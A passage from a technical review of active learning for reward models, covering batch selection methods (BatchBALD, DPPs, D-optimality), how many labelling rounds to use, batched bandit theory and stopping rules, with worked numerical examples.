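This score is submodular too, so the 63% guarantee applies if the score is calculated exactly. That is difficult because the joint entropy covers every possible combination of answers. Ten preference labels have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Kirsch and colleagues calculated the entropy exactly for roughly the first four items in a batch, then estimated it from 10,000 sampled combinations. In *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023) developed an approximation for large batches that needs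 less computation.

Kirsch and colleagues tested BatchBALD on image classification. With batches of 10 handwritten digits, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, while taking the top 10 by BALD needed 250. BatchBALD's learning curve was close to that of choosing one image at a time. They then put three slightly different copies of every digit in the pool. Top-10 selection did worse than random selection on this pool, while BatchBALD still worked well. On a harder set of photographs, BatchBALD needed 1,170 labels to reach 59% accuracy, and BALD needed 1,330. None of these experiments used batches larger than 40, and people genuinely disagree far less about image labels than about preferences, so it is unclear how well BatchBALD would choose several hundred comparisons at once.

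### Keeping similar pairs apart

A simpler approach keeps the single-pair scores and excludes pairs that are too similar. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) developed such methods for robots, and Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh later added to them. People choose between two movements of a simulated robot, and the system learns a reward that is linear in a few handcrafted features, such as speed and distance from the nearest lane. The methods judge how similar two pairs are by the distance between their z vectors.

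For each batch, the system starts with 500,000 pairs, keeps the 200 with the highest information scores and selects 10 of them. Bıyık and colleagues tried several ways of making this last selection:

- Medoid selection groups the 200 pairs into ten clusters and takes the most central pair from each.
- Boundary medoid selection does the same using only pairs on the outer edge of the set, which tend to be further apart.
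- Successive elimination finds the two closest pairs, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten remain.
- A determinantal point process (DPP) assigns each batch a probability that rises with the pairs' scores and falls with their similarity. The system looks for the most probable batch.

In its simplest form, the DPP uses a matrix L with entries qᵢSᵢⱼqⱼ, where qᵢ is the score of pair i and Sᵢⱼ = exp(−d²/2σ²) is the similarity of pairs i and j at distance d. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For a batch of two, the determinant of L is q₁²q₂²(1 − S₁₂²). With σ and every score set to 1, the determinant is 0.01 for Detail 1 and Detail 2, which are 0.1 apart, and 0.998 for Detail 1 and Politeness, which are 2.5 apart.

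D-optimality scored the same two batches at 2.90 and 3.13, a much smaller difference. It gives credit for a repeated question because a second noisy label still improves the estimate. The DPP gives almost no credit for the repeat, so developers who expect noisy labels may want to choose a smaller σ or weight the scores more heavily.

Bıyık and colleagues build the DPP batch greedily, but the 63% guarantee doesn't apply because their matrix has no added identity, so its determinant can shrink as the batch grows. Under the known guarantee, the best batch could be better than the greedy one by a factor that grows roughly as b^(cb), where b is the batch size and c is a constant. They describe another algorithm with a stronger guarantee but prefer the greedy one because it runs much faster on large batches. Comparing every pair with every other also takes a lot of computation in a large pool.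 Shortlisting 200 pairs from a pool of 20,000 reduces the number of similarities from about 200 million to about 20,000.

They tested the methods on five simulated tasks with 100 randomly generated reward functions each. The DPP learned fastest on four tasks and successive elimination on the fifth. Taking the ten highest-scoring pairs came last overall. But the simulated users never made mistakes, which favours diverse batches because asking such a user the same question again brings little benefit.

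The batch methods took about three to four seconds of computing time per question. Designing questions one at a time took 36 to 146 seconds each, partly because that method searched a continuous space of movements instead of a fixed pool. In a separate study, ten people answered 150 questions for each of two tasks, with successive elimination choosing the batches. Sensible driving emerged after about 70 answers. The study did not compare selection methods, so it doesn't show whether diverse batches reduce the number of human labels needed.

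### Sampling in proportion to score

The remedy that takes the least compute is to score the pool once and draw pairs at random, with probability proportional to their scores. Suppose a pool has 100 near-copies of one question, each with a score of 2, and 900 varied questions, each with a score of 1. Taking the 50 highest scores would select only near-copies. With proportional sampling, near-copies would make up about 200/1,100 of the batch, or nine of the 50.

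This method works less well if near-copies make up most of the pool, because it doesn't measure similarity. It also uses labels on low-scoring pairs, but these provide some protection when the scores are wrong, as they often are in early rounds.

### Eight rules for language reward models

Shen and colleagues compared eight scoring rules on text. The main ones are below.

| Rule | What it favours |
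|---|---|
| D-opt | A large determinant of Σ p(1 − p) zzᵀ for the new batch |
| Past-aware D-opt | The same, with the information from earlier labels added |
| det(XtX) | A large determinant of Σ zzᵀ, ignoring predicted preferences |
| Entropy | Predicted probabilities near 50% |
| Maxdiff | Large predicted score gaps |
| Coreset | A subset that would train nearly the same model as the full pool |
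| BatchBALD | High joint information between labels and model |

The last layer of a neural reward model computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, although the whole model isn't linear in its inputs. Shen and colleagues treat those outputs as the features φ and apply the linear formulas to them. They retrain the whole network after each batch, so the features change too.

The experiments used three language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3-8B, to turn each prompt-response pair into an embedding. A small network with three hidden layers of 64 units converted the embedding into a score. The prompts came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, and training used 40,000 of them with ten responses each. Existing reward models simulated the annotators.

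Each round started with 500 random prompts, each with ten responses. That gave 45 possible pairs per prompt, or 22,500 in total, from which the researchers drew 20,000 at random as the candidate pool. Each rule then selected a batch of 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 pairs. The test set had 2,000 prompts with 500 responses each. Shen and colleagues measured how well the reward model ranked the responses to each prompt, and how highly the simulated annotator scored the response the reward model ranked first.

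One quick way to select a D-optimal batch is to calculate how much the determinant for the entire pool would change if each pair in turn counted slightly less, then take the pairs with the largest changes. This avoids building the batch one pair at a time. In effect, the score of a pair is p(1 − p) zᵀM⁻¹z, where M now contains the information from every candidate. A pair scores low if the pool contains many like it.

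This shortcut accounts for crowding in the pool but not for overlap within the batch. With the identity prior added to M, it scores Politeness 0.36, Detail 1 0.34 and Detail 2 0.31, so it finds the best batch of two. If the pool contains a second copy of Politeness, however, both copies fall to 0.26. The shortcut then selects Detail 1 and Detail 2, although the best batch is still one detail pair and one politeness pair. Greedy joint selection would avoid this mistake. The mistake should matter less in a large and varied pool, but Shen and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

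D-opt and past-aware D-opt did best on both datasets and varied less between the five runs than the other rules. The paper shows the results as learning curves and doesn't state a percentage of labels saved. Doubling the number of prompts sampled per round to 1,000, or the width of the hidden layers to 128, made little difference. Shen and colleagues suggest that the rules work well on the last layer because language-model embeddings are already close to linear features. They also suggest that fitting the earlier layers directly, without a probability distribution over them, may explain why D-opt was more stable than BatchBALD.

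With smaller annotation batches, the two D-optimal rules performed better and training was generally more stable. The other rules showed no clear trend. Retraining the small network on 10,000 labels takes only a few minutes, so frequent updates add little time in this set-up. They would add much more for a developer who retrains a full language model as the reward model.

Comparing responses across prompts improved results with every rule, and most of all with entropy, though the two D-optimal rules remained the best. This result depends on having one scale of quality for all prompts, which a simulated annotator always has because it gives every response a number. People may find it hard to say whether a good recipe is better than a good apology, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as good might change too abruptly between prompts for such comparisons to help. The conference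 version, *Active Reward Modeling* (2025), comes with code and embeddings, so other researchers can check these results.

### Doubts about the D-optimal objective

The theory behind D-optimality assumes fixed features, but a neural network's features change during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that researchers have not fully studied how good the local approximations behind these methods are. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that these approximations are good enough to be useful for a small network on fixed embeddings.

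Another objection is that D-optimality has the wrong goal. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that it reduces uncertainty about the weights regardless of whether the preferred response is already clear. Suppose the model estimates one score gap at 3 ± 2 and another at 0.2 ± 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so the preferred response is clear. Zhao and Jun would label the second pair, whose range includes zero. Their rule subtracts the size of the estimated gap from half the width of the range, which gives 2 − 3 = −1 for the first pair and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the second.

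They prove that this can save many labels in a simple case. Suppose there are d independent questions, where one has a small score gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. G-optimality, a related design rule that minimises the largest prediction variance, needs on the order of d/ε² labels to find every winner, while their rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 64 and ε = 0.1, these are 6,400 and 164 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

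The saving applies only when the developer just needs to know which response wins each pair. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the reward gap, which may still be very uncertain after the winner is settled. Finding the winner at a gap of 0.1, where people prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time, may also do little to improve the policy. Zhao and Jun leave open how accuracy on pairs affects the language model trained afterwards. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) makes a similar point about earlier design methods, most of which aim to learn preferences or a reward model. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule also selects one pair at a time, so taking its top 500 would again produce a batch with many near-copies.

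### Larger batches and missing answers

Redundancy does more harm as the batch grows. In the two-feature example, each copy of Detail 1 adds 1 to the detail entry, so b copies give a determinant of 1 + b. The table compares this with the best mix of Detail 1 and Politeness questions, allowing any number of copies of each.

| Batch size b | Detail 1 only | Best mix | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3.13 | 1.04 |
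| 10 | 11 | 22.9 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 101 | 1,485 | 14.7 |

After 100 copies of Detail 1, the variance of the detail weight is about 0.01, but the variance of the politeness weight is still 1. In experiments by Kirsch and colleagues, increasing the batch size from 1 to 40 images made top-b selection substantially worse but BatchBALD only slightly worse.

Even the best mix of 100 comparisons includes each question about 50 times, because there are only two features to learn about. The last layer in Shen and colleagues' experiments has 64 features, so a batch of 500 comparisons covers each direction about eight times on average. Some repetition is useful when labels are noisy, but each repeat adds less information than the one before.

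A developer who chooses a whole batch at once can't use the early answers to choose later questions in that batch. If people gave numerical ratings with constant noise and the features were fixed, the developer could still choose the best questions in advance, because the information would be proportional to Σ zzᵀ, which doesn't depend on the answers. When people choose between two responses instead, the information also depends on p, and the answers change the model's estimate of p. Suppose a developer buys 100 labels on pairs for which the model predicts p = 0.5, and the first 20 show that people choose the more detailed response 95% of the time. The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to about 0.05, so each of the other 80 labels provides about a fifth of the information the developer expected.

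BatchBALD chooses each question in a batch before the earlier ones have been answered, so it averages over the answers they might receive. The question it chooses has to suit all of those possibilities, whereas retraining on the actual answers first allows the next question to be chosen for those answers alone. Kirsch and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, each step in building a BatchBALD batch is at most as good as retraining on the actual answers and then choosing one more question.

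## How many rounds to split a budget into

Making the batches smaller and updating the reward model more often increases adaptivity, the use of earlier labels to choose later comparisons. If R is the number of rounds, counting the seed set as one, there is no adaptivity when R = 1 and the most when each round has one label.

Using more rounds makes sense only if earlier labels change which comparisons are worth buying, the updated reward model can use the information in those labels, and the labels saved cost more than the added rounds. The small search problem below satisfies the first two conditions perfectly, so it shows the most that extra rounds can save.

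### Searching for one weight

Suppose an annotator scores every response as w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × brevity and never makes a mistake. The developer knows everything except w, which lies between 0 and 1. Take a pair in which response A leads by h points on helpfulness and response B leads by g points on brevity. The annotator picks A if wh is greater than (1 − w)g, which is the same as

w > g / (g + h)

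Each comparison therefore shows whether w lies above or below a threshold, and the developer sets the threshold by choosing the pair. The threshold is 0.5 if B's lead on brevity equals A's lead on helpfulness, and 0.75 if B's lead is three times A's.

Now divide the range from 0 to 1 into 1,000 equal intervals and suppose the developer wants to know which one contains w. With a single round, the developer has to test all 999 boundaries, because any of them might be the one that matters. With two rounds, a first batch of 31 comparisons cuts the range into 32 pieces of at most 32 intervals each, and a second batch of 31 tests the boundaries inside the right piece. In general, b comparisons divide the remaining range into b + 1 pieces, so R rounds are enough if

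(b + 1)^R ≥ 1,000

| Rounds | Batch size | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

The second round saves 937 labels because the first 31 answers settle at least 937 of the other 968 boundaries. The third round saves only 35 more, and going from five rounds to ten saves 5 labels.

### The price of a round

Every round has overhead that doesn't depend on batch size, such as preparing and checking the comparisons, waiting for answers and running the update. Let F be this overhead, measured in labels. R rounds of b labels each then use the equivalent of R × (b + F) labels.

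| Rounds | Labels | Total if F = 5 | Total if F = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 1,004 | 1,049 |
| 2 | 62 | 72 | 162 |
| 3 | 27 | 42 | 177 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 220 |
| 5 | 15 | 40 | 265 |
| 10 | 10 | 60 | 510 |

The cheapest plan has four or five rounds if a round costs as much as 5 labels, and two rounds if it costs as much as 35 to 937 labels. Because the range for two rounds is so wide, a developer who can only guess the cost of a round may still pick the right number. Ten rounds are cheapest only if a round costs less than one label.

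For human labels, much of F may come from waiting. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) gives crowdsourcing as an example of a task where the time people take to answer limits the number of rounds. Suppose 40 annotators each judge 20 comparisons an hour, and the update and checks between rounds take four hours. Judging 10,000 comparisons takes 12.5 hours however many rounds there are, but splitting them into ten rounds adds nine pauses, which take 36 hours in total. If the developer pays the annotators while they wait, each pause costs 160 hours of pay, the price of 3,200 labels. If they can do other work instead, the pause only delays the project.

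A developer can avoid the pauses by sending out the next batch while the update is still running, much as Christiano and colleagues ran labelling and training in parallel. The model that selects that batch hasn't learned from the latest answers, so the selection is somewhat less adaptive.

### Mistakes and close calls

Now suppose the annotator has a 10% chance of answering each question wrongly. In the ten-round search, after one wrong answer, every later question is about the wrong part of the range. The chance that all ten answers are right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the developer asks each question five times and takes the majority answer, the chance rises to 92%, using 50 labels. The repeats can share a round, so the search still takes ten rounds. A one-round plan would need repeats at all 999 boundaries, so the adaptive search keeps most of its advantage.

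Close comparisons reduce that advantage much more. The score gap in this example is wh − (1 − w)g, which equals m(w − t), where t is the threshold and m = g + h is the contrast between the two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a contrast of 20, the annotator picks A 88% of the time when w is 0.1 above the threshold, but only 55% when it is 0.01 above. Estimating w precisely therefore takes many labels near the threshold, however many rounds the developer uses.

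The Fisher information that one label gives about w is m²p(1 − p). It is highest, at m²/4, when the threshold is at w. A developer who buys all the labels at once doesn't know w beforehand, so they have to spread the thresholds over the whole range. The table shows how many labels it takes to estimate w with a standard error of 0.01 if the true value is 0.5.

| Contrast m | One round, thresholds spread evenly | Every threshold at w | Ratio |
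|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,830 | 40,000 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 3,283 | 2,500 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 500 | 100 | 5 |

No developer can reach the limit in the "every threshold at w" column, because placing the thresholds there requires knowing w, but a second round comes close. With a contrast of 20, a first round of 50 evenly spread labels locates w to within about 0.03, and a second round of roughly 100 labels with thresholds near that estimate brings the standard error down to 0.01. This takes about 150 labels instead of the 500 needed in a single round. If each round adds overhead equivalent to 50 labels, the total is 550 for one round and 250 for two. Three rounds can't beat 250, because their overhead is 150 and even the limit requires 100 labels.

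Full adaptivity reduced the number of labels by a factor of 100 in the noise-free search, but here the factor is at most 5, and at low contrast there is almost no reduction.

### Why linear regression needs only one round

There are problems in which earlier labels make no difference at all to which comparisons are worth buying. Suppose the annotator gives a numerical rating of how much better A is than B, and the rating has random noise with the same variance σ² on every pair. The average rating is m(w − t). Raising w by 0.01 raises it by 0.01m at every threshold, so a rating is equally informative wherever the developer puts the threshold. With n ratings, the variance of the least-squares estimate of w is

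σ² / (nm²)

This expression contains neither the thresholds nor the ratings. With a contrast of 20 and a noise standard deviation of 2, 100 ratings give a standard error of 0.01 whether the developer buys them in one round or in a hundred. The same holds for a model with many weights, so the developer can choose the whole set of pairs before anyone rates them.

This result holds only if the aim is to estimate the weights. If the developer just needs to know which response wins each pair, the ratings matter even when the noise is constant, because they show which pairs already have a clear winner.

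The Bradley-Terry model lies between the noise-free search and linear regression, because p(1 − p) depends on the reward the developer is trying to learn. When all the candidate pairs are close calls, p(1 − p) stays near 0.25, and the problem behaves like linear regression (the row with a contrast of 1 in the table). When the reward gaps vary widely, the developer can use early answers to find the informative pairs. As the contrast grows, the annotator's answers become almost certain except very near the threshold, and the problem approaches the noise-free search.

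Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, measure this variation by a coefficient κ, the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) over all pairs and all possible weights. At a score gap of D, 1/(p(1 − p)) equals 2 + e^D + e^(−D), which is 4 for an even match, about 150 at a gap of 5 and about 22,000 at a gap of 10. They prove that with active selection, the shortfall in reward from acting on the learned model is at most of order d√(κ/T), ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of features and T the number of labels. The number of labels needed to guarantee a given quality therefore rises in proportion to κ. This is a worst-case guarantee, and actual problems may need far fewer labels.

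For language models, the benefit of adaptivity therefore depends partly on where the responses come from. Two responses from the same policy may often be close in quality, so there is little to learn about p(1 − p) from early labels. A pool of responses from many models of different strengths has a wider range of quality gaps.

Some selection rules leave out p(1 − p). Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose comparisons that increase the determinant of Σ zzᵀ, partly because this matrix takes little computation to update. The labels don't enter the selection score, but they still influence later batches because the updated reward model is used to train the policies that produce the next candidates.

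### Whether the model can use the answers

In the search for w, the update is exact. Each answer rules out part of the range, and the developer uses all of that information to choose the next batch. A neural reward model may learn much less from the same labels. Suppose its update on the first 31 answers in the two-round search is wrong, and the developer places the next 31 thresholds in the wrong piece of the range. All 31 answers then put w on the same side of the thresholds, and together they give only the information that a single label would have given.

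A batch can also be too small to be useful. If a developer adds 100 labels to 10,000 and trains the model on all of them, the new labels make up about 1% of the data. They may change the ranking of the candidate pool less than a different random starting point for training would. The extra round is then mostly wasted, even if a perfect learner could have used the new labels.

Researchers often pick a fixed interval between updates. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024), which uses neural networks to learn from choices between pairs, retrains the network after every 20 comparisons in its experiments. Li and colleagues propose an update for models that are linear in fixed features, such as the last layer of a reward model. It uses each label only once, so the computation per label stays constant as the dataset grows. Frequent updates then need much less computation, but the time spent waiting for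 labels doesn't change.

### Batched bandits

Most of the theory on how many rounds are enough comes from bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options that give noisy rewards with unknown averages. Regret is the total reward the learner loses by not choosing the best option every time. In a batched bandit, the learner must make all the choices in a batch before seeing any of the rewards from that batch. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) analysed the case of two options, with clinical trials as a leading example.

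Gao and colleagues extended the analysis to any number of options. With T choices and R rounds, the lowest worst-case regret a learner can guarantee grows as

T^(1 / (2 − 2^(1−R)))

leaving out logarithms and a factor for the number of options. With unlimited rounds, the exponent falls to 1/2. If the best option leads by a fixed margin, regret instead grows as T^(1/R), again without the logarithms. For T = 10,000, these formulas give the following values.

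| Rounds | Worst case | Fixed margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 464 | 100 |
| 3 | 193 | 22 |
| 4 | 136 | 10 |
| 5 | 116 | 6.3 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 1 |

In the worst case, splitting T choices into about log log T rounds brings the regret within logarithmic factors of the best possible. With base-2 logarithms, log log T is about 3.7 for 10,000 choices and 4.7 for 100 million. With a fixed margin, the number of rounds is closer to log T, or about 9 for 10,000 choices using the natural logarithm. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that once the number of batches reaches a constant multiple of log T, adding more reduces the expected regret by at most a constant factor.

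The pattern is the same as in the search for w, where the second round saved most of the labels. But regret measures something different from the cost of labels. A learner with a single batch never acts on what it learns, so its regret grows in proportion to T, whereas a developer who buys 10,000 labels at once can still train a good reward model on them. Regret also penalises choosing a poor option, while an annotator charges the same to compare two poor responses as two good ones.

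### Batched comparisons

*Batched Dueling Bandits* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022) covers a version closer to preference labelling, in which the learner picks two options at a time and sees only which one wins. In the paper's simplest method, the learner compares every pair of remaining options equally often within a round and drops any option that has clearly lost to another. The number of comparisons per pair grows by a factor of T^(1/R) each round, where T is the total number of comparisons and R is the number of rounds. With about log T rounds, the regret nearly matches the best known result for methods that update after every comparison. The paper also includes a proof that for any method with R rounds, there is a problem on which regret grows at least as fast as T^(1/R), apart from a factor of R².

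The guarantee requires a lot of data. With 10 options, a million comparisons and six rounds, the method compares each pair 10 times in the first round, 100 times in the second and 1,000 times in the third. After 10 comparisons, it can't drop an option even if that option lost all of them. After 1,000, it drops an option only if a rival beat it in more than about 60% of them. By the end of the third round, it may have used 49,950 labels.

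This method assumes only that one option wins at least half of its comparisons with each of the others. The tradeoff is that its worst-case regret grows with the square of the number of options. *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022) notes that, because of this factor, the guarantee stays worse than the best sequential one however many batches are used, and aims to close the gap.

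Agarwal and colleagues avoid the square by making two stronger assumptions. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C by at least the larger of those two margins and at most their sum. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both conditions, but human preferences may not, for example if people judge some pairs by accuracy and others by tone.

A more serious limitation for reward models is that the learner compares the same few options repeatedly, whereas a reward model has to generalise from pairs that each appear once in its training data to new responses.

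### Batches with features

Linear contextual bandits come closer to this task. Each time, the learner sees a new set of options described by features, and it estimates one set of weights for all of them. Yu and Oh (2026), in *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates*, show that about log log T updates are again enough for the best possible worst-case regret, up to logarithmic factors. They also extend the method to generalised linear models, which include the logistic formula used in Bradley-Terry, with a near-optimal guarantee.

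Yu and Oh distinguish between updating a learner's weights, which may have to wait for rewards, and tracking which features its choices have covered, which doesn't. Earlier work often treated both as having to wait. Many methods left the coverage information unused until the end of the batch and needed heavy computation to plan without it. Greedy D-optimal selection uses the same kind of information by updating its matrix after adding each pair to a batch, so a developer can avoid redundant comparisons without adding another round.

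The log log T result assumes that the sets of options keep coming from the same distribution. If they can change arbitrarily, the learner needs many more policy changes. *Almost Optimal Batch-Regret Tradeoff for Batch Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) gives the optimal number as roughly d log T. With 64 features (d) and 10,000 choices (T), this is about 590 instead of 4. If developers retrain the policy between rounds, the responses in the candidate pool change, so the smaller number may not apply.

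Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a similar result for learning from comparisons. Their algorithm updates the reward model only when the determinant of the information matrix has grown by a factor of 1 + C since the last update. This raises the bound on regret by a factor of √(1 + C), or 41% if the developer waits for the determinant to double. The number of updates is at most about

d / ln(1 + C) × ln(1 + T/d)

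if the features have unit scale. With 64 features, 10,000 comparisons and a doubling rule, that allows up to 467 updates, or one for every 21 comparisons on average. All the labels in a batch can come in parallel, but this is still far more rounds than most developers could manage with human annotators. In one dimension, doubling the determinant means doubling the information, whereas in 64 dimensions an increase of about 1.1% in every direction is enough.

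All these results assume fixed, known features and ignore the overhead of each round. A neural network's features change as it trains, so the theory supports the general pattern of diminishing returns more strongly than any particular number of rounds.

### Growing and shrinking batches

In bandit problems, the best schedules use batches that get larger over time. For 10,000 choices in three rounds, the worst-case schedule of Gao and colleagues ends its batches after about 193, 2,683 and 10,000 choices. Their schedule for a fixed margin makes each end point about 21.5 times the previous one, so the batches end after about 22, 464 and 10,000 choices. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (2020) gives a schedule that, with four rounds, ends its batches after 100, 1,000, 3,162 and 10,000 choices.

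The early batches are small because a learner that knows little makes bad choices. Later batches can be large because the learner has already dropped most of the poor options. Gao and colleagues also showed theoretically that deciding each batch's size after seeing the previous results helps by at most a factor of order R², which is small compared with the effect of adding a round when T is large.

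These schedules require the developer to know the total number of choices, T, in advance. If the budget may change, the developer could use a method like the one in *Batched Thompson Sampling* (Kalkanlı and Özgür, 2021), which sets the batches as it goes along and needs at most about log T of them.

When every label costs the same, poor early choices no longer justify a small first batch. In the noise-free search, equal batches are best apart from rounding, because the product of the factors (b + 1) is largest when they are equal. With four rounds, batches of 4, 5, 5 and 5 divide the range into 5 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,080 pieces, so 19 labels are enough instead of 20. If each round adds the equivalent of 5 labels, the total is 39, one less than for the best plan with equal batches.

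Growing batches make sense again once the labels are noisy. In the two-round plan for a contrast of 20, the first 50 labels were enough for a rough estimate, and the larger second batch provided most of the information. Growing batches also keep the new labels from becoming a negligible share of the data. A developer with a budget of 10,000 labels could buy 625, then another 625, then 1,250, 2,500 and 5,000, so that each round after the first doubles the dataset. The drawback is that a model trained on only half the labels chooses the entire final batch of 5,000.

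Batches can shrink when the developer stops asking about pairs that are already clear. The phased algorithm of Zhao and Jun doubles its target precision each round, then drops the pairs whose estimated gap is large enough. Doubling the precision takes four times as many labels per pair. In the earlier example of 64 independent questions, one with a score gap of 0.1 and the rest with a gap of 1, the batches would be roughly 64, 256, 16, 64 and 256, leaving out constants, logarithms and a minimum batch size that the proof requires. The batch shrinks after the second round because 63 of the questions are settled, but the last one then needs more labels each round.

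### Using rounds to decide how much to buy

Even when earlier labels don't affect which comparisons are best, several rounds can help a developer find out how many labels to buy. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues model this decision in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2022). In one of their examples, a start-up has five years to build an object detector with an average precision of 95%. Each image costs $1, missing the target costs $1 million, and the company decides once a year how many images to buy.

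Let q₀ be the amount of data at the start, q_r the amount after round r, c the price of one example and P the penalty for missing the target. The total cost is

c(q_R − q₀) + P if the final model misses the target

The developer doesn't know how much data the target requires. To estimate it, Mahmood and colleagues train the model on subsets of the data collected so far and fit a curve to the scores. They repeat the fit on resampled versions of the results, which gives a distribution of possible requirements. Let F(q) be the probability that q examples are enough. They then choose the purchases for all the remaining rounds to minimise the expected cost,

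c Σ (q_r − q_(r−1)) (1 − F(q_(r−1))) + P(1 − F(q_R))

The developer pays for round r only if the data from the previous rounds wasn't enough, which has probability 1 − F(q_(r−1)). After each round, the developer tests the model, stops if it has reached the target, and otherwise updates the estimate.

Suppose each label costs $1, the developer needs somewhere between 5,000 and 15,000 labels, with every number equally likely, and the penalty for having too few is too high to risk. With one round, the developer has to buy all 15,000. With two, it is best to buy 10,000 first. There is a 50% chance that this is enough, and if it isn't, the developer buys the other 5,000, so the expected cost is $12,500. With three rounds, the best stopping points are 8,333, 11,667 and 15,000 labels, and the expected cost is $11,667. With R rounds, the expected cost is $10,000 + $5,000/R. The second round therefore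 saves $2,500, the third $833 and the fourth $417, even though the developer picks every comparison at random.

Mahmood and colleagues tested the method on six image datasets. The table shows how often it missed the target on two of them, and how much more than the minimum it spent on data when it reached it.

| Rounds | ImageNet: missed | ImageNet: overspent | BDD100K: missed | BDD100K: overspent |
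|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 49% | 12% | 203% |
| 3 | 5% | 16% | 0% | 72% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 0% | 35% |

Simply extrapolating a fitted curve missed the ImageNet target 99% of the time with one round and 56% of the time with five. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimate also helped.

The model has no fixed charge per round, so allowing another round never makes the best plan worse. Adding a charge would limit the number of rounds, as it did in the search for w. The experiments drew new data at random, but Mahmood and colleagues suggest that a developer could decide how much data to collect and then use active learning to choose the examples. That could make the forecast less reliable, because a batch chosen by the latest model may improve the score more or less than earlier batches of the same size did.

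### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop when the budget runs out. A developer can stop earlier if the expected saving from another round is smaller than the overhead of running it. In the noise-free search, moving from two rounds to three saves 35 labels, which is worthwhile if the overhead of a round is equivalent to 5 labels but not if it is equivalent to 50. For a real reward model, the developer has to estimate the saving from the results of earlier rounds, and it may be too small to measure.

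Zhao and Jun's phased algorithm stops when the preferred response is clear for every pair. This can take a very long time if some pairs are nearly tied. A pair with a score gap of 0.01 needs on the order of 10,000 labels. A developer could set a minimum gap and treat pairs with a smaller gap as ties.

Their guarantee also requires extra labels. The confidence bound they use applies only if the choice of comparisons didn't depend on earlier answers, so after the last round the algorithm collects new labels for all the comparisons from its main rounds and fits the final model to those labels alone. This roughly doubles the number of labels in that phase. Their simpler greedy algorithm skips this step and stops at a preset budget.

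Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' algorithm also stops within a round. It collects candidate pairs and calculates how much information it would gain in total by labelling every pair once. It then selects the most informative pairs one at a time, repeating some if necessary, until the selected pairs would provide that much information. It needs no labels to do this, because the measure of information depends only on the features.

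Stopping at a target score, as Mahmood and colleagues do, requires a reliable test. In their simulations, the model's score comes from a learning curve and has no sampling error when they decide whether to stop. Accuracy measured on 1,000 held-out preference labels has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the true accuracy is 69% and the target is 70%, the model has about a 25% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests the model on fresh labels after each of three rounds and its true accuracy stays at 69%, the chance of at least one false pass is 57%. More rounds therefore increase the risk of stopping too early, unless the rule requires a margin above the target or a second test to confirm the result.

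## Experiments on batch size and update frequency

In theory, the first few extra rounds save the most labels. To test this on a real reward model, a researcher would fix the annotation budget B, vary the batch size between runs, and compare the final models. Very few published experiments do this, and the closest ones usually change something else along with the batch size.

If the policy stays fixed and the researcher picks comparisons at random, the labels come from the same distribution whether they arrive in one batch or in a hundred, so batch size should make no difference to the final model. If the results do differ, the training procedure is the cause. Running both random and active selection at every batch size would show how much of a gain comes from better-informed choices.

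### Tests that vary the batch size

Shen and colleagues came closest to a direct test with language models. They tried batches of 125 to 1,000 comparisons and report better results with smaller ones. Each round used a pool of 20,000 candidate pairs, whatever the batch size. To collect 10,000 labels, a selection rule scores 1.6 million candidates with batches of 125, taking 0.6% of each pool, but only 200,000 with batches of 1,000, taking 5%. Small batches may therefore do better partly because there are more candidates to choose from. Drawing 20 candidates per label at every batch size would remove this difference.

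In *RENEW* (2026), the batch size also changes the amount of training. The experiment concerns world models, which predict how an environment responds to an agent's actions, and has a fixed budget of 10,000 labels. The method ranks K predicted sequences at a time, which yields K − 1 labels per ranking, and makes one gradient update per batch. Raising K from 2 to 8 increases the labels per update from about 64 to about 450, so the budget allows 22 updates instead of 156. Having fewer updates hurt more than the longer rankings helped. But this is weak evidence about adaptivity, because the researchers could have made several updates on each larger batch.

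Melikidze and colleagues use a design that would avoid this problem. They select comparisons with one reward model, then train a separate one on the collected labels for evaluation. In a test of batch size, every final model could start from the same weights and train for the same number of steps, so only the choice of comparisons would differ.

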